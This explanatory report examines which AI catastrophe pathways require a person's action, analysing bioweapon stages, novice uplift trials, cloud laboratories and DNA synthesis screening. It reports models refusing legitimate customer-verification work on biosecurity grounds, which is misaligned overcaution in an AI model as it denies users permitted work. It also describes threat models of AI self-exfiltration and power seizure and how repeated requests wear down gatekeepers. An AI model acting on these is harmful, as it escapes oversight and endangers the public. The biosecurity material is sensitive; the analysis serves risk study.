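# Which AI catastrophe pathways must pass through a step that a person carries out?

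## When does a harm depend on something a person must do?

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe a catastrophe as a chain of events that starts with something an AI system can do and ends in large-scale harm. In many of these chains, a person has to act at some point, such as by handling a laboratory sample, approving an order, clicking a link, sending a payment, casting a vote or obeying a command. This step matters for safety because the person might refuse. It matters much less if the person wants the harm, if the step can be bypassed, or if software now does the same job.

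Five pathways show how much the person's part can vary. In a biological attack, an AI system helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. In a cyberattack, an AI system breaks into computers, or helps someone do so, and the services that rely on those computers fail. Large-scale financial theft relies on weak account security or on account holders whom an AI system has deceived. An AI system might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there. A small group, or conceivably an AI system itself, might use AI to seize political power or to manipulate the people who grant it.

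The wording of a threat can determine in advance whether it involves a person. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists AI abilities that would call for burdensome precautions. One is the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, which involves a person by definition. The entry on finding and exploiting software flaws mentions nobody. Karnofsky also pictured AI as something like a remote worker, able to converse, write code and use the internet but not to do tasks that rely on physical presence or relationships. Under that assumption, a person must carry out every physical step. The assumption was a sensible simplification for a list of near-term dangers, but it is not evidence that people are unavoidable.

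A *pathway* is a sequence of events leading from what an AI system does, or helps someone do, to large-scale harm. A *route* is one way of completing a pathway, and most pathways have several. A *human step* is an action in a route that a person carries out, such as clicking, paying, signing or working at a laboratory bench. A *mandatory human step* is a human step, or a set of them, that no available route avoids. A *chokepoint* is a mandatory human step where the person can notice the danger and refuse, and where refusing stops the harm.

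These definitions start the pathway with what the AI system does or helps someone do. If it started earlier, every AI catastrophe would depend on a person, because people build every AI system and switch it on. The definitions also count only available routes. A route that only a well-funded state could complete is not available to a lone criminal, and a route that nobody can complete this year may become available next year. A claim that some harm needs a person is therefore a claim about a particular actor at a particular date.

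### Who the person is

If every route to a poisoning requires somebody to pour the poison, that human step is mandatory but protects no one, because the person who pours is the poisoner. The poisoner is a *perpetrator*, a person who wants the harm and so will not refuse to act. The need for a perpetrator can still limit the damage, but only because few people want mass murder and some of those who do lack the skill for it (laboratory skill is the usual example).

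Some harms have no perpetrator. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks lack a clear one. He classes the gradual loss of human control over an economy run by AI as unintentional. People take part in every stage of such a process, though perhaps none of them wants the result.

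A *gatekeeper* is a person or organisation whose approval the route requires and who has a reason to refuse harmful requests. Examples are a supplier that vets its customers and a bank officer who must countersign large transfers. This role is the most likely to create a chokepoint, but not every gatekeeper does. A gatekeeper fails the first condition if they cannot tell a harmful request from an ordinary one, and fails the last if the requester can get approval elsewhere. Gatekeepers also often approve harmful requests that they could have refused.

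Other people in the chain don't want to cause harm but still provide little protection against it. A *deceived victim* clicks a link or sends money, but would have refused if they had understood what was happening. A *paid or unwitting helper* does one part of the work, such as forwarding a parcel or setting up an account, without knowing its purpose. A helper can refuse, but the perpetrator can usually find another. An *official who obeys*, such as a soldier or a civil servant, often does understand what the order means. Officials might stop a seizure of power if a thousand of them refused, but one refusal is seldom enough.

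A person's role depends on what they know and want at the time. A bank officer who takes a bribe changes from a gatekeeper to a helper, and one who believes a forged document becomes a deceived victim. An organisation chart that shows a signature at some step therefore doesn't establish that the signer will act as a check.

### The test

To find out whether a harm depends on a person, one can proceed as follows.

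1. Fix the harm, its rough size, and the actor who might bring it about.
2. List the routes that this actor could complete at the date in question.
3. Write out the steps of each route and mark those that a person carries out.
4. Look for a route with no mark on it. A single one shows that people are avoidable. If every route has at least one mark, the human steps taken together are mandatory.
5. At each marked step, ask who stands there, whether that person could notice the danger and refuse, and whether a refusal would end the attempt or only divert it.

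A route succeeds only if every step in it succeeds (AND), and the pathway succeeds if at least one route does (OR). Safety engineers have long drawn such structures as fault trees. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the analyst starts from an undesired event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could produce it. The first large-scale application of the technique was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

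The same structure can be drawn as a graph in which the routes are paths from the starting point to the harm. If deleting every human step leaves no path to the harm, the human steps form what graph theorists call a cut set. Engineers use the term differently. In a fault tree, a "minimal cut set" is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the disaster, so it corresponds to a route rather than to a set of steps that blocks every route.

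A cut set made of many people is weaker than it looks. If a dangerous material is available only from ten suppliers, and a person vets orders at each one, every route to the harm includes a mandatory human step. But the harm is prevented only if all ten refuse. A buyer turned away by nine strict suppliers can still get the material from a careless tenth after a short delay. If every order instead needed the same official's signature, that one person's refusal would be enough to block it. The test in step 4 gives the same result for both arrangements, and step 5 distinguishes them.

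### Putting numbers on the routes

The yes-or-no test ignores how likely each route is. A route without people might be so difficult that a human check on the other routes still does nearly all the protective work. Probabilities bring this out. Let p₁ be the chance that the first step of a route succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Then:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

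If the routes are independent of one another, the harm fails to happen only when every route fails:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − P(route A)) × (1 − P(route B)) × …

The figures in the table below are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each route has three steps. In route A, the middle step is getting a person's approval, which succeeds one time in ten. In route B, the middle step is instead getting past a technical obstacle, which succeeds one time in fifty.

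| Situation | Route A (a person approves) | Route B (no person) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.008 | about 0.048 |
| The person becomes ten times harder to get past | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.008 | about 0.012 |
| The person stays that strict, and automation eases route B | 0.004 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | about 0.084 |

Making the person ten times stricter cuts the total only fourfold, because it doesn't affect route B. Even if the person never approved anything harmful, the total would still be 0.008. In the last row, the approver is as strict as in the row above, but the total is almost twice what it was at the start. An inspector who examined only the approver's record would find nothing wrong. In this example, route B made it possible to avoid people from the beginning, and automation made that matter more.

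Repeated requests can also defeat a human check. If a gatekeeper wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 independent requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the gatekeeper would have to err only about once in 10,000 requests. This formula assumes that each request has the same independent chance of approval. Repetition gains nothing if the gatekeeper reliably refuses that kind of request, and a wary gatekeeper may start refusing everything from a persistent requester. A requester who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. AI makes the problem more pressing because software can write the hundredth request about as easily as the first.

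### Chains in published risk models

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model harm as the result of a chain of events. They define risk as the product of how often someone starts the chain, the probability that the whole chain then takes place, and the harm if it does. In their six-step method, the analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators such as benchmark scores, has experts judge how those indicators change each part, and combines the results by simulation. They argue that modeling the chain exposes bottlenecks where precautions would help most. A bottleneck is any step that makes success unlikely or expensive, so it may be a person or a shortage of computing power.

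A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), splits the first term into the number of attackers and how often they attack. AI could increase either one without making any step in the chain easier. A human check that misses a constant share of attacks would then let more of them through.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of gate. In its treatment of cyberattack, an attacker may get into a network by phishing, which works only if somebody falls for a message, or by exploiting a software flaw, which need not involve anyone on the victim's side. The paper therefore gives the chance of getting in as 1 − (1 − p_phish) × (1 − p_vuln). Phishing is only one branch of an OR gate, so nobody has to click for the attacker to get in, no matter how many real attacks have begun with a click.

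For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of six stages, but they do not treat every stage as one obstacle. They hold that an attacker who is blocked at acquisition or delivery could try another way through that stage. Giving such a stage a single small probability understates the danger. They reserve the plain AND for what they call "genuine chokepoints". Their use of "chokepoint" is wider than the one defined above because it does not require a person to be present or able to refuse. They leave open whether acquisition and delivery offer enough substitutes, which they concede is a contested expert judgement.

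In the model by Anterola and colleagues, even very large AI help with information may barely change the product while the physical stages stay hard. But design software and laboratory automation are making those stages easier, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the reassurance they provide is "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". This is a real example of the last row of the table.

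Chin addresses the role of people more directly than the others, because one of the seven dimensions in his scheme is whether the risk arises from humans, AI or both. He enters "humans" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and "AI" for a sudden loss of control. For cyberattack he enters "variable", because an attack can stay entirely in the digital domain and in theory needs no human involvement. These entries don't establish whether a harm must depend on a person. Chin describes one example scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities, as he acknowledges, and a single scenario can show that a route exists but not that every route includes a person. Biological weapons, for example, appear in two of his scenarios. In the biological one, a malicious person designs, produces and releases the agent, while in the loss-of-control one, which he takes from a work of fiction,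 an AI system creates bioweapons and builds drones.

### Making several steps easier at once

Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons depends on what happens to a chain of steps when some of them get easier. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected that studies of the time tested one early step, access to information, when harm requires all the later ones too. They recommended "whole-chain risk analysis", which covers materials, skills and facilities as well as the information a model can provide. Their findings about what AI could do are out of date now that there are newer models, but their objection to the method is still sound. Under the product formula, a chain with one impossible step has zero probability, however easy the other steps become.

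The mathematics of longer and shorter chains of steps goes back to *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which asks whether a deliberate biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. In the model, an actor must succeed at N independent steps. The chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The paper finds that if an attack did occur, the perpetrator would likely be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As N falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

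A long chain of steps stops nearly all weak actors, and shortening it lets many more of them succeed, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a weak actor passes each step with probability 0.5 and a strong one with probability 0.9, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time and each weak one about 0.1%, so the expected number of successes among the hundred weak actors is about 0.1. With three steps, the strong actor succeeds about 73% of the time, and the expected number of successes among the weak actors rises to about 12.

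Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use this result to argue against Peppin and colleagues. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins. They judge that it could ease four of the seven steps in a standard biological risk chain, though they call this judgement subjective. On their reading of Sandberg and Nelson, easing several steps effectively shortens the chain, so a tool can raise the risk without transforming the whole chain.

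This is correct but incomplete. If four steps each go from a probability of 0.5 to near certainty, the product rises sixteenfold. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. If one of the three remaining steps has a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of the whole route cannot exceed one in a thousand, even after the sixteenfold increase. Peppin and colleagues focus on this limit, and Qureshi and colleagues focus on the gain from easing the other steps. If a route includes a gatekeeper, then as AI makes the other steps easier, the route's probability rises towards the chance of getting past that one person, and prevention depends increasingly on them rather than on several obstacles.

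### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formulas treat events as more independent than they are. A team skilled enough to clear one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next, so Anterola and colleagues estimate each stage separately for each level of attacker. If two human approvers each pass one bad request in ten, both should pass a given bad request only once in a hundred, but if they rely on the same forged document, the figure may be close to one in ten. Similarly, three routes with a 50% chance each give a total chance of 87.5% if they are independent, but 50% if all three depend entirely on the same event. Bayesian networks, which represent explicitly how one event's probability depends on another's, can in principle account for these dependencies, though Jackson and colleagues note that the networks become hard to compute as they grow and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated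 numbers for them.

Those numbers are the next weakness. Anterola and colleagues describe every parameter in their cyber model as their own prior, chosen for illustration. When they varied just two of the step probabilities in one attack chain over a plausible range, the product for the whole chain moved from about 0.05 to about 0.12. They consider the problem different in kind, and worse, for biological weapons, because nobody has observed how often sophisticated attackers try, how often they complete the chain or how many people they would kill, so there are no data to correct a bad guess. Errors also compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of six step probabilities is too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 64. To deal with this, Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges instead of single figures and carry the ranges through the simulation,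 which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. They also don't claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption, where it is hard even to say what the steps are.

The biggest weakness in any claim that a person is unavoidable is that there may be routes no one has identified. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, accept this assumption for reactors and aircraft but reject it for general-purpose AI operating in open-ended settings. They add that the field has no agreed state of the art. Discovering a new route can show that a human step thought to be mandatory is avoidable, but it can never make an avoidable step mandatory. One working route without people is enough to show that a person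 is avoidable for as long as that route stays open, whereas finding a person in every known route doesn't show that undiscovered routes need one.

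## Does making a biological weapon still need human hands?

A biological attack goes through five broad stages: intent, design, acquisition, production and release. Intent is somebody's decision to cause harm. Design is information work (reading, planning, choosing) that can all be done on a computer. Acquisition involves both placing orders, which is paperwork, and receiving physical materials. Some suppliers, such as the companies that make synthetic DNA, check orders before filling them. Production and release are physical. An AI model that produces only text and code can advise on any of these stages, but design is the only one it could finish without a person.

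Design is already moving toward needing less human involvement. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven AI agents could use specialist programs for biological design. An AI agent carries out many-step tasks by using software, accounts or equipment, and these agents were built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agents could get started with the programs, which might reduce the expertise a person needs to use them. So if people are unavoidable on this pathway, the reason must lie in the physical stages.

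### What written instructions leave out

People usually think those stages are hard because they require *tacit knowledge*, the skill that written instructions do not convey. A baker can write down the quantities and the oven temperature, but not quite how the dough feels when it is ready. Laboratory biology depends on a good deal of this knowledge, so a person can follow a complete set of instructions and still fail without knowing why.

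Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argued in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that there is a lasting barrier to making biological weapons. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument to AI. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions then took three more years of testing. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Staff at another facility had the same trouble with a second weapon.

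She argues that no individual can hold all the knowledge such a project needs. Some of it is personal and partly unconscious, so people can pass it on only by working together for a long time. Some belongs to a team and tends to be lost when the team breaks up, and some is part of an organisation's habits. Secrecy makes all this knowledge harder to build, because people trying to avoid detection organise themselves in ways that hinder learning. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as cases suggesting that the mere prospect of an inspection or a police visit can make a programme halt, move its equipment or destroy its stock.

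She therefore objects that a model can only give a novice instructions, and that a novice who lacks the skill to carry them out also can't tell when they are wrong.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think this groups together skills that differ widely in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. They need weeks to months to learn to run a procedure in order and on time or to recognise common failures, months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. The scientists accept that the skills that take longest to learn are real barriers, but argue that a dangerous outcome may not require them.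 As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM engineering biology competition each year.

Those figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because students learn in working laboratories, from teachers, and in the open, conditions a covert group wouldn't have. The Soviet evidence is also limited, because it concerns plants that were trying to manufacture a weapon for a state. A smaller and cruder effort might not need much of what those plants lacked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, and that people who assess only the early stages miss most of the difficulty. The disagreement is about which skills a catastrophe of a given size requires, and no one can test that by experiment.

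Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than SecureBio. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they argue that language models can put into words what makes such a project succeed. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a biological test case and judged the guidance accurate. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills for a violent purpose, but it comes from chemistry, where the materials are not alive. The Soviet plant, moreover, had already received accurate guidance. Finding out whether such guidance is enough means giving it to novices in a laboratory and seeing how they do.

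### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group technique or told them which supplies to use. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus but used low-risk materials, and the main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks.

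Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting success to a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Experts and practised forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. Because far fewer people finished than planned, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

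Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated the *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform with AI help than with other resources alone, at about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. But other results point the same way. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on the easiest core task.

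So the trial gives fair evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. Its results are consistent with either no effect or a doubling. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested each task separately rather than a whole project from start to finish. It didn't include trained biologists, who might get more from the same models because they can spot a bad answer.

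The results also give a real example of steps that are not independent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates on the three core tasks of 69%, 18% and 16% with AI, and 55%, 12% and 18% without. If the tasks had been independent, about 2% of people with AI and 1% of those without would have finished all three. The actual rates were two and a half times as high with AI and more than five times as high without. One task was open only to people who had passed another, and presumably the same few capable people kept succeeding. A risk model that multiplied average rates would have undercounted these people, who matter most for this pathway.

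### Bad hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that much of the novices' trouble at the bench had started at the computer. The participants' own ratings fit the more obvious explanation, that most of them failed because they lacked manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text only describes.

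In one task, the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right items from a stock list, a step that involved only information. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong items, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

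The 41% figure probably overstates how many of the others would have succeeded if somebody had corrected their choices, because people who saw through bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even so, part of what looked in the trial like a lasting limit on human skill was a fault in the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

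The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Active Site has committed to repeating the work, but no trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Earlier hands-on trials were much smaller, with ten participants or fewer. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from outdated models and probably understates how much current ones can help, though by how much is unknown.

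### Much larger gains on a computer

The same generation of models helped novices far more on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight problem sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those.

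The scores behind the multiple are low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts them at roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, which matters more for whether a person is necessary. The person was a handicap on these information tasks, but was still the only one who could handle objects in the laboratory.

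Newer tests suggest that some of what counts as tacit knowledge is becoming information work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that documents can't adapt a published procedure to a new setting for their readers. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, collected 149 cases in which working scientists had made such adaptations and asked nine models to do the same. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. So the models have only part of this skill, and the test covered changing the text of a procedure, not carrying it out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced a test of another part of the craft, reading results. Its 100 routine tasks use raw experimental data, on the grounds that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images that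 tidier tests leave out.

Developers now treat their models as able to help people make known weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict for Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, noted how much it depends on labour-intensive evaluations. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator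 Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Both thresholds measure expertise. The lower one refers explicitly to "someone", and a model could pass the higher one by replacing every expert adviser on a project while people still did all the bench work. Anthropic's verdicts are therefore evidence about how skilled the person has to be, but only weak evidence about whether a person is needed at all.

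### Machines at the bench

Laboratory automation is the more direct threat to the human step. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a *cloud laboratory*, an automated laboratory that runs experiments customers submit remotely, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, software checked that the machines could physically carry them out, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. The aim was to make one harmless protein more cheaply.

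Over six rounds, the system ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut production cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to get there.

Machines replaced much of the manual work, since no one had to move liquid by hand 36,000 times. But OpenAI reports that people still had to handle reagents and oversee improvements to the procedure, and that practical details of laboratory work still need experienced operators. The task also suited the equipment. Robots are best at repeating a small operation thousands of times with slight variations, and they help much less with a project made of many different steps, each done a few times. OpenAI claims the result only for one protein and one production system.

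Later systems have gone further in some respects. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that perform it. According to Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory robot and its instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench.

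All of these divide the work in much the same way. The AI plans and gives orders, machines do the repetitive handling, and people do the odd jobs in between, such as filling, fetching, unjamming and judging by eye. A run stops if nobody does these jobs, and they are hard to automate because each one is different, though general-purpose robots might eventually do them. But they take far less skill than the work that has been automated. Turner makes a related point about AutoDNA, which still depends on the expertise of the people who built and maintain the laboratory, even though the person who requests an experiment need not supply any.

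### Who runs the laboratory

This matters for safety because those people are usually not the customer. A perpetrator who makes a weapon personally does the lab work alone, so nobody else is there to refuse. One who sends the work to a cloud laboratory no longer needs the manual skill, but depends on a company whose staff have strong reasons to refuse. Outsourcing can therefore add people who are able to stop the work.

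How much this matters today depends on how many such laboratories exist, and estimates vary widely. The writer Rob Reid estimated "dozens, maybe a hundred" on Sam Harris's podcast. RAND's 2025 survey *Documenting Cloud Labs* identified 15 organisations worldwide. Most of those seem to be facilities that companies run for their own research. In early 2026 only a handful sold access to outside scientists, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, and Strateos was by then shifting towards installing its software in clients' own buildings. The estimates differ partly because some firms use the term "cloud lab" for specialised services that rely heavily on staff. The lower estimate is closer if the term covers only laboratories that let a stranger buy general laboratory work remotely.

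A contract with Emerald, a cloud laboratory, reportedly starts above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing an experiment, and its staff normally help a new customer get a procedure running and ask what the procedure is and what it is for. Biosecurity specialists want providers to make these checks systematic by verifying each customer's identity and screening the materials and procedures customers submit, under international standards. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats cloud laboratories as a new kind of business that poses challenges for export controls, which governments use to restrict trade in sensitive goods and technology.

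Providers currently have to talk to their customers because the machines need so much setting up, and these conversations are part of the safeguard. As the software improves, providers will have less need to talk to customers, and this check will survive only if they decide to keep it.

### Whose hands they are

No published system carries a biological project through production without people, and release is also physical. On the evidence available in December 2026, every known route to a biological attack therefore includes a human step that is mandatory in the sense defined earlier. Secret state programmes may have automated more than outsiders know, but states have plenty of willing staff and gain little by replacing them.

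Whether laboratory work is a chokepoint depends on whether the attacker is an AI system or a person. An AI system pursuing the harm for its own ends would need to hire people or control robots, and anyone it recruited might become suspicious and quit. A human attacker can avoid this problem by doing the work personally.

The remaining protection is that few people are both willing and skilled enough to attack. Laboratory advice from AI has no obvious effect on how many people are willing, but it could increase the number who have the skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models increased that number modestly if at all, and the corrected count of failures suggests that better models would increase it more. Skill could therefore become less scarce even if people still do all the physical work. Refusal has to come from someone else the attacker needs, which for anyone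 working without a cloud laboratory mainly means the people who supply the materials.

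## Who has to approve an order for synthetic DNA?

Biosecurity specialists pay more attention to companies that make DNA to order than to any other supplier a biological attacker might need. DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose sequence carries an organism's genetic instructions. A machine makes *synthetic DNA* by building the chain to match a sequence stored on a computer, so nobody has to extract the DNA from a living thing. A scientist can order a sequence online and receive the DNA by post, or buy a machine called a *benchtop synthesiser* to make it in their own laboratory.

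Most synthetic DNA goes into useful work such as vaccines and diagnostics. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, point out that legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens, so a supplier can't refuse all such orders. They also explain that synthetic DNA worries people more than other laboratory supplies do because someone with the necessary skill could use it to create a pathogen without first obtaining a live sample. Scientists showed this was possible in 2002 by synthesising poliovirus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe American screening since then as a series of reactions by companies and the government.

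Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. They cite work by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which evaluated more than 200 other physical chokepoints and then decided to put more effort into synthesis. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, synthesis is a practical choice because a supplier can learn from a DNA order both what the customer wants and who the customer is. An order for glassware reveals much less, because every laboratory uses glassware.

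### What the supplier checks

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes how a supplier that follows good practice handles an order. When a customer opens an account, the supplier verifies their identity and basic legitimacy. When the customer places an order, the supplier checks the delivery and payment details, and software compares the requested DNA with databases of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds no match, the order can go ahead. If it finds one, a specialist has to decide whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. The specialist may ask for evidence, such as a grant award or a biosafety approval, then ships the order or rejects it.

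A person's judgement therefore enters late, and only for some orders. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the specialist may never see the order. For sequence screening alone, the chance of stopping a dangerous order is:

P(stopped) = P(software flags it) × P(specialist refuses it, given the flag)

As an illustration, if the software flagged 95% of dangerous orders and the specialist refused 90% of those, together they would stop 85.5%. A specialist who never made a mistake would raise the figure only to 95%. This calculation leaves out the initial customer check, which adds some protection because the supplier may turn away a suspicious buyer before any sequence arrives. But much of the safety of the human decision depends on software that somebody has to keep current. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that AI-designed sequences had led screening companies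 to update their software.

The specialist's part is hard to reduce to rules. When Rose and colleagues reviewed the field, it had no agreed definition of a legitimate customer. They asked, for example, whether a scientist needs relevant publications, and whether a company registration is enough to show that a new diagnostics firm is legitimate. Suppliers were settling such questions case by case, which takes scarce expertise. Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates that screening a flagged order costs £0.53 for the sequence check and £73 for the customer check.

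### How much of the human check AI can do

Much of that £73 pays for looking up information, and AI models can already do a good deal of this work. Acelas and colleagues tested five models on the follow-up checks for 41 customer profiles based on real researchers, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models had to confirm that the customer worked at the stated institution, that the institution worked in life science, and that the email domain belonged to it. They also searched sanctions lists and looked for earlier work related to the order. The researchers excluded several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

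The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, was correct on 90.2% of the checks that ended in a verdict. Two human experts were correct on 89.0%. With only 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least roughly 10 to 14 percentage points, so the AI might be somewhat better or worse than the experts. A fully manual check cost $14.04 per customer, while a check with AI help cost $1.18.

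About $1.08 of that $1.18 still pays for a person, who reads the AI's report and decides what to do with the order. This person spends a little over a minute on each customer, compared with more than 15 minutes for the manual check. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep the final decision, partly because the models' error rate is still too high for security work. But their experiment measured how well the models gathered information, not whether the decisions to ship or reject were right. The main test also didn't include customers who were trying to deceive anyone. The experiment is good evidence that AI can do the research behind an approval, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer who spends about a minute on each customer would catch a mistake in the AI's report.

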